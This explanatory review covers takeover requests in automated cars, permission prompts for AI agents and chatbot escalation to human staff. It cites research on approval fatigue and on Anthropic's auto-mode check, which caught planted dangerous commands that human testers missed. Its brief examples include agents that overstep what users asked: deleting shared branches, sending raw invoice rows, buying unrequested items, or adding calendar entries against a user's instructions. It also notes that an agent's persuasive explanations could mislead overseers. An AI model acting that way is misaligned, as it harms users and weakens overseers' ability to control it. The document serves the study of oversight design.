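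These findings concern what drivers preferred. Wiehr and colleagues do not report how soon the participants took over or how well they then drove, but they cite earlier experiments that measured behaviour. In one, a sound before the request led drivers to look at the road more and put their other task aside sooner. In another, drivers who heard and saw an early explanation of the right manoeuvre responded faster and had more time left before a potential collision. The explanation may have helped because it told them what to do.

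A car also can't always give thirty seconds' notice. A map can show roadworks far ahead, but Wiehr and colleagues call it unrealistic to predict thirty seconds ahead that a nearby driver will run a red light. The system in their experiment appeared to foresee erratic driving because the researchers had scripted it.

### Reasons on request

Giving drivers the reason only if they want it can save time. Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, tested this with 30 drivers and two small talking robots on the dashboard of a simulator. On the first drive, the robot said what was happening and why, all at once. On the second, it said only what was happening, and drivers could ask for "more information" up to twice per event.

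Eighteen of the 30 drivers preferred to hear everything at once. Some liked having the action explained or felt more confident, while others found the extra detail distracting. Of the 12 who preferred to ask, some valued the sense of control. But nine of the 30 never asked for anything, and only three asked about more than four events. Participants said that having to ask could be dangerous under time pressure.

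The choice of robot had no significant effect on stated trust or on how soon people took over. The timing result is hard to interpret because measurement started when the robot finished saying "please take over", and drivers acted about two seconds later. If the reason came after those words, drivers acted before hearing much of it, and if it came before them, the measurement left out the time spent giving it. Everyone also heard the full version first, so they already knew what kind of detail they could request.

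Accuracy mattered more than how the robots offered information. For half of the drivers, a third of the information was wrong. These drivers took 2.45 seconds to take over, compared with 1.54 seconds for those who heard only accurate information, a difference of 33 metres at 130 km/h. Taylor and colleagues suggest that drivers spent the extra time checking the road for confirmation.

They also argue that full explanations can hide a system's unreliability. When drivers had to ask for reasons, those with the inaccurate robot refused more takeover requests than the others did, but not when they heard the reasons automatically. The evidence is thin because drivers refused only nine of the 240 requests in the whole experiment. Drivers with the inaccurate robot also reached a slightly higher top speed after a full explanation (90 km/h compared with 85), which the researchers attribute to misplaced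 confidence.

### "Why", "how" and "what will"

*Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou, 2022) describes an experiment by Koo and colleagues (2015) in which a car took control from its driver and braked for an obstacle. A "how" message described the action ("the car is braking") and a "why" message gave the cause ("obstacle ahead"). People who heard only the "how" message drove worse, because they tried to take back control without understanding what the car was doing. The "why" message improved understanding and trust. People who heard both messages drove most safely but had the heaviest mental workload.

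This is good evidence that a reason can prevent a wrong action. It is weaker evidence about takeover requests, because the drivers in Koo and colleagues' study needed a reason not to intervene, whereas a driver who receives a takeover request has to act and will often see the obstacle when they look up.

Du and colleagues (2021) studied actual takeovers, comparing "why" information, which explained the request, with "what will" information, which described what the car would do next. According to Avetisyan and colleagues, drivers found the system easier to use and more useful when they received "what will" information, with or without "why" information. These are the drivers' opinions, and Avetisyan and colleagues say only that such opinions could lead to better takeovers.

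Taylor and colleagues cite a related finding from research on other automated systems. When time was short, people who received a system's reasoning along with its plan and expected results trusted it more than people who received only the plan and results, but they understood the situation less well and performed worse.

Avetisyan and colleagues cite Du and colleagues (2019) and others as finding that explanations before a car acts promote more trust than explanations afterwards. In their own experiment, they showed videos of six driving situations to 340 people online. Trust was highest when the explanation covered both what the car had detected and what that meant, and adding a prediction did not raise trust further. Mental workload was also higher with that explanation. Nobody in the experiment had to drive, so it cannot show how a busy driver would cope with the extra workload.

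### Trust after a takeover

Körber and colleagues (2018) avoided the time pressure of a takeover by explaining it afterwards. Forty drivers went through three takeovers in a simulator, with causes that varied in how obvious they were. The half who received explanations felt more strongly that they understood the system and the reasons for the requests, but the explanations had no overall effect on trust or acceptance. Acceptance was high in both groups before and after the drive.

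In one exception, trust fell among drivers who received an explanation after a takeover caused by roadwork, but stayed the same in the other group. Perhaps drivers thought less of the car after learning that it couldn't handle ordinary roadworks. If so, their trust may have come to match the car's abilities more closely. The fall could also be due to chance, with 20 drivers in each group and three takeovers to compare. An explanation given after a takeover comes too late to help with that takeover, though it might help with the next one.

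Drivers' trust also changes during a drive when the car gives no explanation. In a simulator experiment with 31 people who played Tetris while the car drove, average trust on a seven-point scale fell from 5.52 to 5.28 after a takeover request and returned to 5.52 once the automation resumed. Trust fell again after a second request near the end and had not recovered when the experiment finished. The drivers had only one more short period of automated driving after that request, so the decline may have been temporary.

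A follow-up experiment with 47 people replaced the takeover requests with a malfunction that made the car pull over and stop. Before the drive, the researchers told some participants that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors, and let them practise with such a stop. After the malfunction, trust fell by 0.08 points in this group and by 0.47 among unprepared participants. Only the unprepared group showed a significant dip and recovery. But the groups had 12 and 11 members, and the researchers did not test whether the two dips differed. The experiment also could not separate the effect of the explanation from that of the practice. Still, the preparation did not significantly lower initial trust, and it took no time away from driving.

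### When a reason is worth the time

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, offer a way to judge whether drivers have enough time to use what a car tells them. They asked 315 people to rate the gains and losses from decisions such as braking for a possible collision, then weighted the ratings by how often the car's recommendations were right. Suppose a car that is right 90% of the time recommends braking. If a driver rates braking at +8 when the danger is real and −2 when it isn't, braking is worth

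0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−2) = 7.0.

If carrying on is rated −10 and +1 in the same two cases, its value is −8.9, so braking is the better choice. The researchers compared the value of the choices drivers made in a simulator with the value of the best available choices.

When drivers had more than about 3.5 seconds to decide, their choices were close to the best possible. With less time, they fell back on simple, cautious decisions, such as always avoiding a collision, whatever the car recommended. The experiment tested only recommendations, but a driver with no time to weigh a recommendation is unlikely to have time for the reasons behind it. If a hazard is three seconds away, a driver may be able to use only a sharp sound and a picture of hands on a wheel.

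When there is more time, a reason is most useful if it changes what the driver should do and the driver couldn't see the cause at a glance. From "Load falling from truck", a driver knows where to look and what to avoid. "Roadworks ahead" adds little once the cones are in view. Drivers can't see a sensor fault, so the message "Sensor fault" can stop them from searching the road for a danger that isn't there. At 130 km/h, a car travels 72 metres while the driver waits for a five-word reason, and more than 500 metres during the 35-word explanation from Wiehr and colleagues' experiment.

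The car can therefore give much of the explanation before or after the request. It can describe its general limits before the journey, announce mapped roadworks well ahead, and limit the request itself to a few words about the hazard or the action needed. It can give a fuller account once it is driving itself again or has parked, and the manufacturer can build that account from the log that Regulation 157 already requires.

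A direct test is needed to find out how much those few words help. Wiehr and colleagues compared messages with and without reasons but did not report driving performance, Taylor and colleagues always made the reasons available, and Körber and colleagues gave theirs too late to affect the takeover. Newer work often focuses on the signal itself. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders in SAE Level 3 Automated Driving* (2026), for example, concerns the timing of reminders that combine smell and sound. A useful experiment would give some drivers a short, true reason and others only the signal, vary whether the cause was visible, and measure how soon they looked in the right place and how safely they drove over the next 40 seconds.

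## AI agents that stop to ask permission

An AI agent usually requests permission because a fixed rule covers that type of action, even if the agent could easily carry it out, whereas a car requests a takeover because it has reached something it can't handle. Agents act by calling *tools*, which are operations such as editing a file, sending an email or making a payment. The language model proposes a call, and the software around it checks the call against a set of rules. The software then carries out the call, blocks it, or pauses and shows the user a permission prompt.

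Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the AI company's coding agent, Claude Code, can read and search files freely but, in its original default setting, needs approval to run a command or change a file. The user sees the proposed action and can allow it, refuse it, or tell the software not to ask again about similar ones. Amazon's Bedrock Agents makes two kinds of request, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). One asks the user only to confirm an action, and the other lets them change its details or add information first. Many agents make no request until they have finished, and the user inspects only the final result. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes this arrangement as the dominant one.

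When a rule requires an agent to ask permission for certain types of action, a prompt doesn't mean the agent is unsure. Someone who sees forty prompts in a morning can't tell which one deserves attention unless the wording makes it clear.

### What one prompt leaves out

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor summary totals only. Partway through, the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The user then sees a prompt such as "Send report.csv to the auditor?", with buttons to allow or deny it. The user has permitted the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable, but approving the request would send the raw invoice rows, which the user had ruled out.

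The prompt leaves out four things:

| Missing information | What the prompt could have said |
|---|---|
| Purpose | "You asked for the auditor to get summary totals only." |
| Effect | "This file contains individual invoice rows, which the auditor will be able to read." |
| Reversibility | "You can't recall the email after sending it." |
| Why it needs a person | "Your settings require approval for every email. Nothing has checked this file against your instructions." |

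A user who saw an action's purpose next to its effect would notice at once if the two conflicted. The agent's reason for asking matters too, because a prompt can suggest that the agent has already checked the action when it hasn't.

Showing the full raw action doesn't necessarily fill these gaps. In an example adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of work in a software project). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A permission prompt showing that command would have been accurate, but the user would have had to work out its effect.

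Hossain and colleagues tested how much a fuller prompt helps. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers and gave each 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The action's exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
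| Details, the user's instructions and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

For the invoice file, volunteers read in the statement of consequence that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows" and would go to the auditor. The statement did not label this a violation, so they still had to compare it with the instructions.

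Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. Arranging them around the consequence may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower than with the log (95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher). When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

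Fuller prompts also take longer to read and lead people to refuse more legitimate actions, and these drawbacks grow when unsafe requests are rare. Suppose that 10 requests in 1,000 are unsafe and people behave as they did in the experiment. With the best screen, they would approve two or three unsafe actions, instead of five or six with the short description. But they would also refuse about 140 legitimate actions instead of about 80, and spend nearly five more hours reading. It therefore makes sense to reserve the fullest prompts for actions that could do serious harm.

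### Anthropic's planted commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Anthropic had earlier reported 93%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because most requests are probably harmless. If one in 1,000 requests were dangerous, a reviewer who refused only those would approve 99.9%.

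Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

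The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 planted commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which an automated check reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so using both would have stopped 943. Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

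The artificial setting probably made people less careful. Testers were not working on their own projects, had nothing to lose by approving a bad command, and may not have known the test environment well enough to recognise what was out of place. But knowing that they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people at different points and does not track individuals as they tired.

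Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it benefits if customers let agents run for longer. It does not say how it chose the dangerous commands, or how often testers and auto mode stopped safe ones during the experiment. The rate for safe commands matters because a check that blocked everything would catch 100% of the dangerous ones. In an earlier internal test, auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted. Even so, the 75-percentage-point gap in the August experiment is too large for these weaknesses to explain easily. The experiment is good evidence that people often approve dangerous commands, but weaker evidence of the exact rate on real projects.

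Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had mostly chosen their own mode, so differences in their work could explain some of the gap.

On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In October it announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

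Under manual approval, a prompt meant only that the action was of a certain type. In auto mode, when the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer route but sometimes asks the user for approval. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software returns to manual approvals. A prompt that follows a block is therefore more worth reading, especially if it explains why the action was blocked. The software already gives the agent this reason with each refusal.

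### Can people do this job?

These results may mean that people are bad at reviewing an agent's actions, which would be a reason to take the decision away from them. But people may instead have learned not to read the prompts because they are frequent and poorly explained, which would be a reason to ask less often and more clearly.

The decline over a session fits the second reading. Developers of agents call this *approval fatigue*, which is similar to alarm fatigue in hospitals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* reports that both Anthropic and Perplexity, an AI search company, regard it as a core vulnerability. Users also examine some requests more closely than others. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. But rejecting a plan often means preferring a different approach, which is easier than spotting a dangerous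 command.

Testers missed about 83% of the planted commands even early in a session, so fatigue within the session can't be the whole explanation. They may already have had a years-long habit of clicking through dialogue boxes, or they may not have understood the commands. In Hossain and colleagues' study, volunteers approved far fewer unsafe requests when they had more facts, which suggests that the prompt's content is part of the problem. But even with the best screen, they approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests in a session of only about 20 minutes.

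Showing people fewer permission prompts does not necessarily make them more careful with the rest. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as answering email and arranging a trip. Seven went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

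One group approved or refused every action, and blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. In a second group, an automated reviewer sent the users ten actions to decide on, including all seven unrequested ones, and the users blocked 53.9% of those seven. The third group wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and accessing private data. They saw 10.9 prompts on average but blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group that reviewed everything. The difference from the automated-review group was less certain.

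The rules gave little protection because people rarely used them to decide anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which only postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when prompted.

Yan's experiment does not rule out approval fatigue, because 18 prompts are few compared with the dozens or hundreds a developer may face in a day. The groups also differed in more than the number of prompts, and participants had no real money or privacy at risk. Some participants may have welcomed the extra help. In the group that wrote rules, all 31 people who saw a request to phone the airport and confirm the flight approved it.

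Both readings seem partly right. Repeated or poorly worded prompts make people worse at reviewing, but people also miss a lot in short sessions with good information. None of these experiments varied the number of prompts and their quality separately. An experiment that did would show how much an organisation could gain by improving its prompts before replacing the reviewer.

### The argument that oversight wears people down

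Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem goes deeper than tired users and bad prompts. In their phrase, "oversight degrades the overseer". The argument has four steps:

1. An agent's user has to get their own work done while also judging the safety of each action, and the agent produces information faster than anyone can read it.
2. When most decisions are routine, people fall back on quick judgements, and they find it hard to switch to careful thinking for the one request that needs it.
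3. The more work people hand over, the less they practise the skills they would need to spot a mistake. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to the "irony of automation" that Bainbridge described in 1983, in which automation leaves operators least prepared for the moments when they are most needed.
4. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, agents may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, which weakens review further.

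Mitchell and colleagues propose changes for developers and for organisations that use agents. Developers could have users record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" before a high-stakes approval. They could also group related actions into one review and let software check anything that needs no judgement. Organisations could schedule breaks, rotate reviewers, have people regularly do the task without AI, and stop rewarding the volume of output. They could also plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, as Anthropic did. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to judge performance.

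One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The paper replies that users evaluate a search engine's results but must authorise an agent's actions. Another objection is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. The paper replies that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now, and that users' approval is a poor guide to whether oversight is working.

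The objection most relevant to explanations is that better tools and more transparency will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but argue that explanations depend on users' attention, which declines with long use. An explanation can also be wrong, or settle the user's opinion before they have thought about the case.

This position paper reports no experiment of its own. The steps in its argument about attention fit Anthropic's results, but those results cover single sessions and can't show a lasting loss of skill. Much of the evidence for skill loss comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays. Clear prompts might keep working for people who also keep up their skills. Repeating Hossain and colleagues' experiment after several months of daily use would test the argument directly.

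If Mitchell and colleagues are right, auto mode has a drawback too. Someone who reviews an agent's work only after three blocks in a row will have followed less of it than someone who approved every step, even inattentively, so a prompt at that point needs to include much more context.

### Whether people want to be asked

People may want a chance to approve an action even if they would approve it without much thought. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, observed 20 computer science students using OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that can send messages and change files. The students gave it five everyday tasks, including finding a payment deadline, comparing internships, and writing and sending an email to a professor. The version in the study sent the email without showing it to them first.

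After the email task, the students rated their desire for the agent to ask before acting at 4.65 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 2.40 to 2.85 for the other tasks. Trust was lowest for the email task, at 3.10. All 20 students mentioned the lack of a confirmation step, although most thought the email itself was adequate or good. One acknowledged telling the agent to send it but still expected a chance to review it.

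Pochampally and colleagues call this *delegation regret*, discomfort that an agent acted without authorisation even though it did the work competently. High stakes alone did not produce it. Students were much less concerned when the agent checked whether a graded assignment was ready to submit, since they could verify the answer before acting on it. The email could not be unsent and was visible to someone else, but the study can't separate the effects of these two factors. Every student did the tasks in the same order, and nobody used a version that showed a preview.

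*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that start work without being asked. Thirty students and professionals read scenarios about such agents. In one, a language learner has told the agent always to get confirmation before adding review sessions to a calendar. The agent first proposes a time, explains what the session would cover, and says, "I haven't changed your calendar or any reminder yet." Two days later, it adds a session without asking and reports it afterwards.

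When the work was equally good, participants chose the agent that respected the user's wishes about when to act in 88.3% of comparisons. Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an agent stopped respecting those wishes, even though its work was correct, and rose by only 1.27 points when an agent began respecting them again. The users in the scenarios differed in how much independence they wanted to give the agent, so these results don't show a general preference for being asked. Participants also judged the agents from scenarios and didn't experience the interruptions themselves.

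Users can want a permission prompt that doesn't protect them. Participants in all three of Yan's groups felt highly in control, although one group blocked far fewer unrequested actions.

### Better requests

**Fewer prompts** are the simplest improvement, but Yan's results show that how designers remove them matters. Yan suggests showing users how many prompts a rule would produce, and turning repeated approvals into narrow rules that the user confirms, such as allowing messages to one colleague. For reversible actions, a short countdown could let the agent proceed unless the user cancels. Yan didn't test any of these ideas. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of a real preference, so designers should be careful about letting software turn it into a permanent rule. It also recommends letting users reject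 one action without ruling out the whole approach, or reject the approach without ruling out the action.

**A preview** shows the email, payment or file change before it takes effect. Fifteen of the 20 students in Pochampally and colleagues' study wanted better previews, but this doesn't show that previews improve decisions. Showing users more can also mislead them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) studied an agent that displays its plan and a record of each action. Hossain and colleagues report that an interface from this research helped people find errors faster but also increased their false confidence.

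**A plain statement of consequence** has the best support, based on Hossain and colleagues' experiment, though much of the benefit there came from showing the facts in any form. The statement also has to come from a reliable source. In their design, separate software records what the agent does and which files it uses, without relying on the agent's own account. Anthropic made a similar choice for auto mode. Its check reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to the wrong decision. An agent that writes the reason in its own permission prompt could mislead users in the same way.

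Even separate software makes mistakes. When Hossain and colleagues tested theirs on 120 unsafe requests, it identified 107, missed seven, and marked the other six as lacking enough information to judge. They recommend telling users when information is missing. Nobody has yet tested whether people notice when a confident statement about an action's consequences is wrong.

**A typed question with a default** replaces "allow or deny" with a specific choice and states what will happen if nobody answers in time. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) includes such questions in a draft technical standard for people and agents who work together. For the invoices, the question might be "Which file should the auditor get?", with the options "totals only", "all invoice rows" and "neither", and a note that the agent will send nothing if nobody answers by five o'clock.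 The user would have to think about what the file contains, and the agent could do other work while it waits.

The default matters because busy people will often leave it in place. Sending nothing is safe here, but a missed payment deadline could be as harmful as a wrong payment. The standard also requires software to distinguish a deliberate decision not to act from silence or a timeout, so that nobody later mistakes an unanswered question for approval. The standard is a specification with working software and includes no user study, so it provides no evidence that typed questions lead to better answers.

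### Handing over unfinished work

Sometimes an agent needs a person to take over the task, not just approve a step. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, proposes a handover package containing the goal, the progress so far, the reason for stopping, the saved state of the work and suggested next steps. For the invoices, it might look like this:

- **Goal:** Reconcile March's invoices and send the auditor summary totals only.
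- **Progress:** Matched 212 of 214 invoices. Checked the totals for those 212 against the bank statement. Sent nothing.
- **Reason for stopping:** Two invoices have no purchase order, and the agent can't open the purchasing system.
- **Saved work:** The totals so far are in totals.csv.
- **Suggested next step:** Look up the two purchase orders, then restart the agent or add the amounts by hand.

Users need the reason for stopping so that they know what to fix. They need the progress line so that they don't repeat finished work or, worse, assume that the agent has finished something it hasn't. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) assessed the handover notes that coding agents wrote when they met a persistent obstacle. It rated 74.1% of the notes sufficient for someone to act on immediately and the rest as needing some important clarification. Agents reliably reported what was broken but often left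 out what they had already fixed or verified. The paper recommends that software explicitly prompt agents to report saved changes, unfinished work and the results of any checks.

*Handoff Debt* (2026) gives an example of a note that lets readers distinguish recorded facts from the agent's opinion. Software records the changed files, the latest test and its result, while the agent adds its understanding of the problem, any remaining uncertainty and a recommended next action. These notes pass from one coding agent to another, however, so they don't show what a person would need.

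Handover notes have not been tested on people. Ratings can show that a note contains the right information, but not that a busy person understands it and continues the task correctly. Companies already sell systems that give context to the person taking over. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) describes how Microsoft's Copilot Studio passes a conversation's history to a human representative, and how Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary. It found no evidence that anyone had tested, in either case, whether the person taking over understood what they received.

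## Chatbots that pass a user to a human

When a coding agent stops, its user can often finish the work, but a customer using a company's chatbot usually can't, because only the company's staff can pay the claim or issue the refund. The customer has to wait for a staff member and needs to know whether one will actually take over.

### From the trigger to the first human reply

Suppose the customer with the ruined kitchen floor asks the insurer's chatbot why the claim is still unpaid. The chatbot can look up the claim but has no authority to decide what caused the leak. Passing the customer to a human then takes five steps, and the customer needs different information at each one.

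| Step | What the customer should learn | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger: the software detects a question it can't settle, signs of frustration, or a request for a person | What the chatbot can't do | "I can see your claim, but I can't judge what caused the leak." |
| Message: the chatbot announces the transfer | Who will take over | "I'm passing you to a claims handler." |
| Wait: the request joins a queue | How long it will take, and whether it is safe to leave | "This should take about 20 minutes. If you close this window, the handler will email you." |
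| Transfer: the handler receives the conversation | What the handler can see | "The handler can read this chat and see your photographs." |
| First human reply | That a person is now writing, and what happens next | "I'm Maria, a claims handler. A plumber's report would probably settle this." |

The wait is the easiest step to describe badly. Telling a customer that someone will reply "shortly" is honest if staff answer within a minute, but not if the queue lasts all afternoon. The first human reply is the customer's first evidence that the transfer worked. If Maria begins by asking what the problem is, the customer learns that the chatbot's promise about the photographs was not kept.

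How early customers learn that they can reach a person also seems to matter. *More Than a Bot?* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment by Huang and Dootson in which people read about a chatbot that failed. Those who learned only after the failure that they could speak to an employee reacted more aggressively than those who had known from the start.

### Trust after a chatbot fails

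Many escalations follow a chatbot failure. In *Conversational Breakdown in a Customer Service Chatbot*, Følstad, Law and van As (2024) asked 257 people in the UK to complete three tasks with a fictitious bank's chatbot. For most of them, the chatbot failed at one task. It misread the question, asked them to rephrase it, and then gave up without offering to transfer them to a person.

On a seven-point scale, overall trust in the chatbot averaged about 5.2 when nothing went wrong, between 4.3 and 4.4 when the first task failed, and about 3.5 when the last task failed. Trust in the chatbot for the failed task was close to the minimum regardless of when the failure happened, but trust for the next successful task was 5 or more. The stakes made no significant difference. People who couldn't get help with an unknown transaction lost about as much trust as those who couldn't schedule a payment.

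An escalation usually ends the chatbot's part in the conversation, so the failure is the last thing the customer sees it do. In this experiment, a failure was worst when it came last, since no later success could make up for it. A good answer from a person might repair the damage, but no participant got one.

One version of the experiment included a kind of referral, although the researchers did not design it to test escalation. When the chatbot worked properly, it asked people with an unknown transaction for the amount, date and direction of the payment. If money had left the account, it then said that a representative would look into the matter and get in touch. The 31 people who did this task without a failure rated the chatbot 4.46 on it, compared with 5.9 and 5.6 on the two tasks they saw it answer. Other participants rated it between 1.0 and 1.2 when it gave up on the unknown-transaction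 task.

A referral may therefore reduce trust far less than a dead end does. The comparison is rough, because the working chatbot also asked sensible questions, and not everyone will have chosen the option that led to a representative. Følstad and colleagues think the rating was lower than for the other tasks because an unknown transaction is worrying.

Customers may also judge a failure differently if they know that a machine was responsible. Mozafari, Weiger and Hammerschmidt, in *Trust me, I'm a bot*, showed 197 people a scripted chat with "Leon", an energy company's service agent. In one version, Leon could not register the customer's contract at a new address. At the end, half of the participants learned that Leon was a chatbot. Among those who had seen the failure, trust averaged 4.06 if they learned this and 3.55 if they did not. Those who learned it rated Leon's honesty and goodwill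 higher, but not its competence. The researchers suggest that this is because people cope better with a failure when they can identify its cause.

In a separate experiment, Leon succeeded at a task with money at stake, and learning that it was a chatbot lowered trust from 6.56 to 6.10. Even so, disclosing the chatbot only when it fails would be a poor policy even if it worked, and there is little evidence for it. In the experiment that included failures, the effect of disclosure did not differ significantly between failed and successful chats. A chatbot that says it is automated at the start gives customers the explanation before they need it.

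### The Alibaba experiment

The largest experiment on escalation took place on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, in August 2024. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 680,676 chats involving 647 customer service workers. From mid-August, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised an AI agent that answered standardised requests, and they handled all other chats themselves. The other 345 handled every chat without the agent.

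The standardised requests made up 5.8% of the chats. With the agent, these chats became about 15% shorter, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. Ratings for the supervisors' other chats rose by 0.09 points, apparently because the supervisors switched away from those customers less often. Across all chats, service became slightly faster and its quality did not change significantly.

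Supervisors could take over a chat at any time. Software also passed chats to the supervisor when it detected requests beyond the agent's abilities or signs of frustration. Wang and colleagues compared each type of chat with similar ones that a worker had handled without AI.

| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Duration | Customers returning with the same problem within 7 days | Rating |
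|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software escalated a technical problem | 44.1% | +21% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Software escalated a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Supervisor stepped in first | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Nobody stepped in | 35.0% | −48% | No significant change | −0.86 |

(The durations are ordinary percentages. Wang and colleagues read their logarithmic estimates directly as percentages, which gives 40.8% instead of 50% for frustrated customers.)

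After a technical escalation, customers were as satisfied as if a person had served them throughout, though the chat took longer. Human help made much less difference once customers had become frustrated. Ratings alone exaggerate this contrast, because customers served entirely by the AI agent were nearly as dissatisfied. More of the frustrated customers had to come back, which is a clearer sign of trouble.

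Random assignment supports the finding that ratings fell overall, but not the comparison between types of escalation. The researchers matched chats on the subject, the tone and urgency of the customer's first message, and the records of the customer and worker, but could not match them on how the conversation later developed. A chat entered the frustrated group only if the customer became unhappy, while its match might have gone well or badly. Ratings would therefore differ somewhat even if the agent frustrated no more people than a human worker did.

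Workers also made less effort in chats escalated because of user frustration. They sent an average of 8.9 messages after taking over, compared with 10.0 after a technical escalation, and a language model rated them proactive in 44% of the chats, compared with 57% after a technical escalation. Their empathy scores were about the same. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers gave up on conversations they thought they couldn't rescue, since the software tended to detect frustration late in the chat.

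Pay could be part of the reason. Under the new process, workers earned a quality-based bonus on the chats they handled from start to finish, but their pay for the agent's chats depended only on volume. A worker gained little from spending ten more minutes on an angry customer. Pay alone can't explain why they made more effort after technical escalations, which paid the same, but it may have made the hard cases easier to give up on.

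Wang and colleagues do not say what customers were told about the switch from the agent to a person. In their sample conversation, a customer who paid 653 asks why only 598 was refunded. The agent replies that the refund went through and there is no issue. A worker then takes over, asks the customer to wait, and finds a service fee that was left out of the refund request. No message marks the change, so the customer could easily think that one assistant denied the problem and then solved it.

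If that was the normal practice, it may have contributed to the poor results with frustrated customers. The paper mentions that the agent's failed attempts could lead customers to doubt the identity or competence of whoever was serving them. Someone who suspects they are arguing with a machine has no reason to be reassured by another apology unless they know a person wrote it. The insurer could test this by telling customers in a random half of its escalations, "I'm a person, and I've just taken over from the chatbot."

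### Telling customers that people work behind the chatbot

Gnewuch and colleagues tested such announcements. In February 2019, a telecommunications company served 8,966 customers through "Lisa, an automated chatbot". When the software was less than 95% confident that it had recognised what a customer wanted, it passed the message to an employee, who answered through the same chat window. Before the experiment, the company had not told customers about this.

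The researchers randomly varied two notices. One, in the welcome message, told customers that if Lisa didn't know the answer, "my human colleague will read your message and give you an answer". The other, shown when an employee stepped in, said that Lisa didn't know the answer and would pass the question to a human colleague. Customers who didn't get the second notice saw "Currently looking for an answer to your question" instead.

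| Notice | Words per customer message | Employee replies per chat | Employee time per chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7.1 | 0.74 | 0.64 minutes |
| At the start | 8.8 | 1.03 | 0.88 minutes |
| When an employee stepped in | 7.2 | 1.02 | 0.90 minutes |
| Both | 8.9 | 1.26 | 1.05 minutes |

Customers who knew about the employees wrote longer and more natural sentences, more as they would to a person. Employees sent these customers 38% to 70% more replies per chat, and the researchers estimate that the cost of human involvement rose by the same range. The notices did not measurably improve the chance that a customer's problem would be solved. The notice at the start also made customers slightly more negative and more likely to ask for an employee, though only 3.3% of all chats included such a request.

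Gnewuch and colleagues attribute the extra work to the change in writing style, because natural sentences were harder for the software to classify than keywords. This fits the notice at the start, but it fits the later notice less well. Customers who saw only the later notice wrote barely longer messages, yet employees sent just as many extra replies. Perhaps these customers asked more questions once they knew a person was there.

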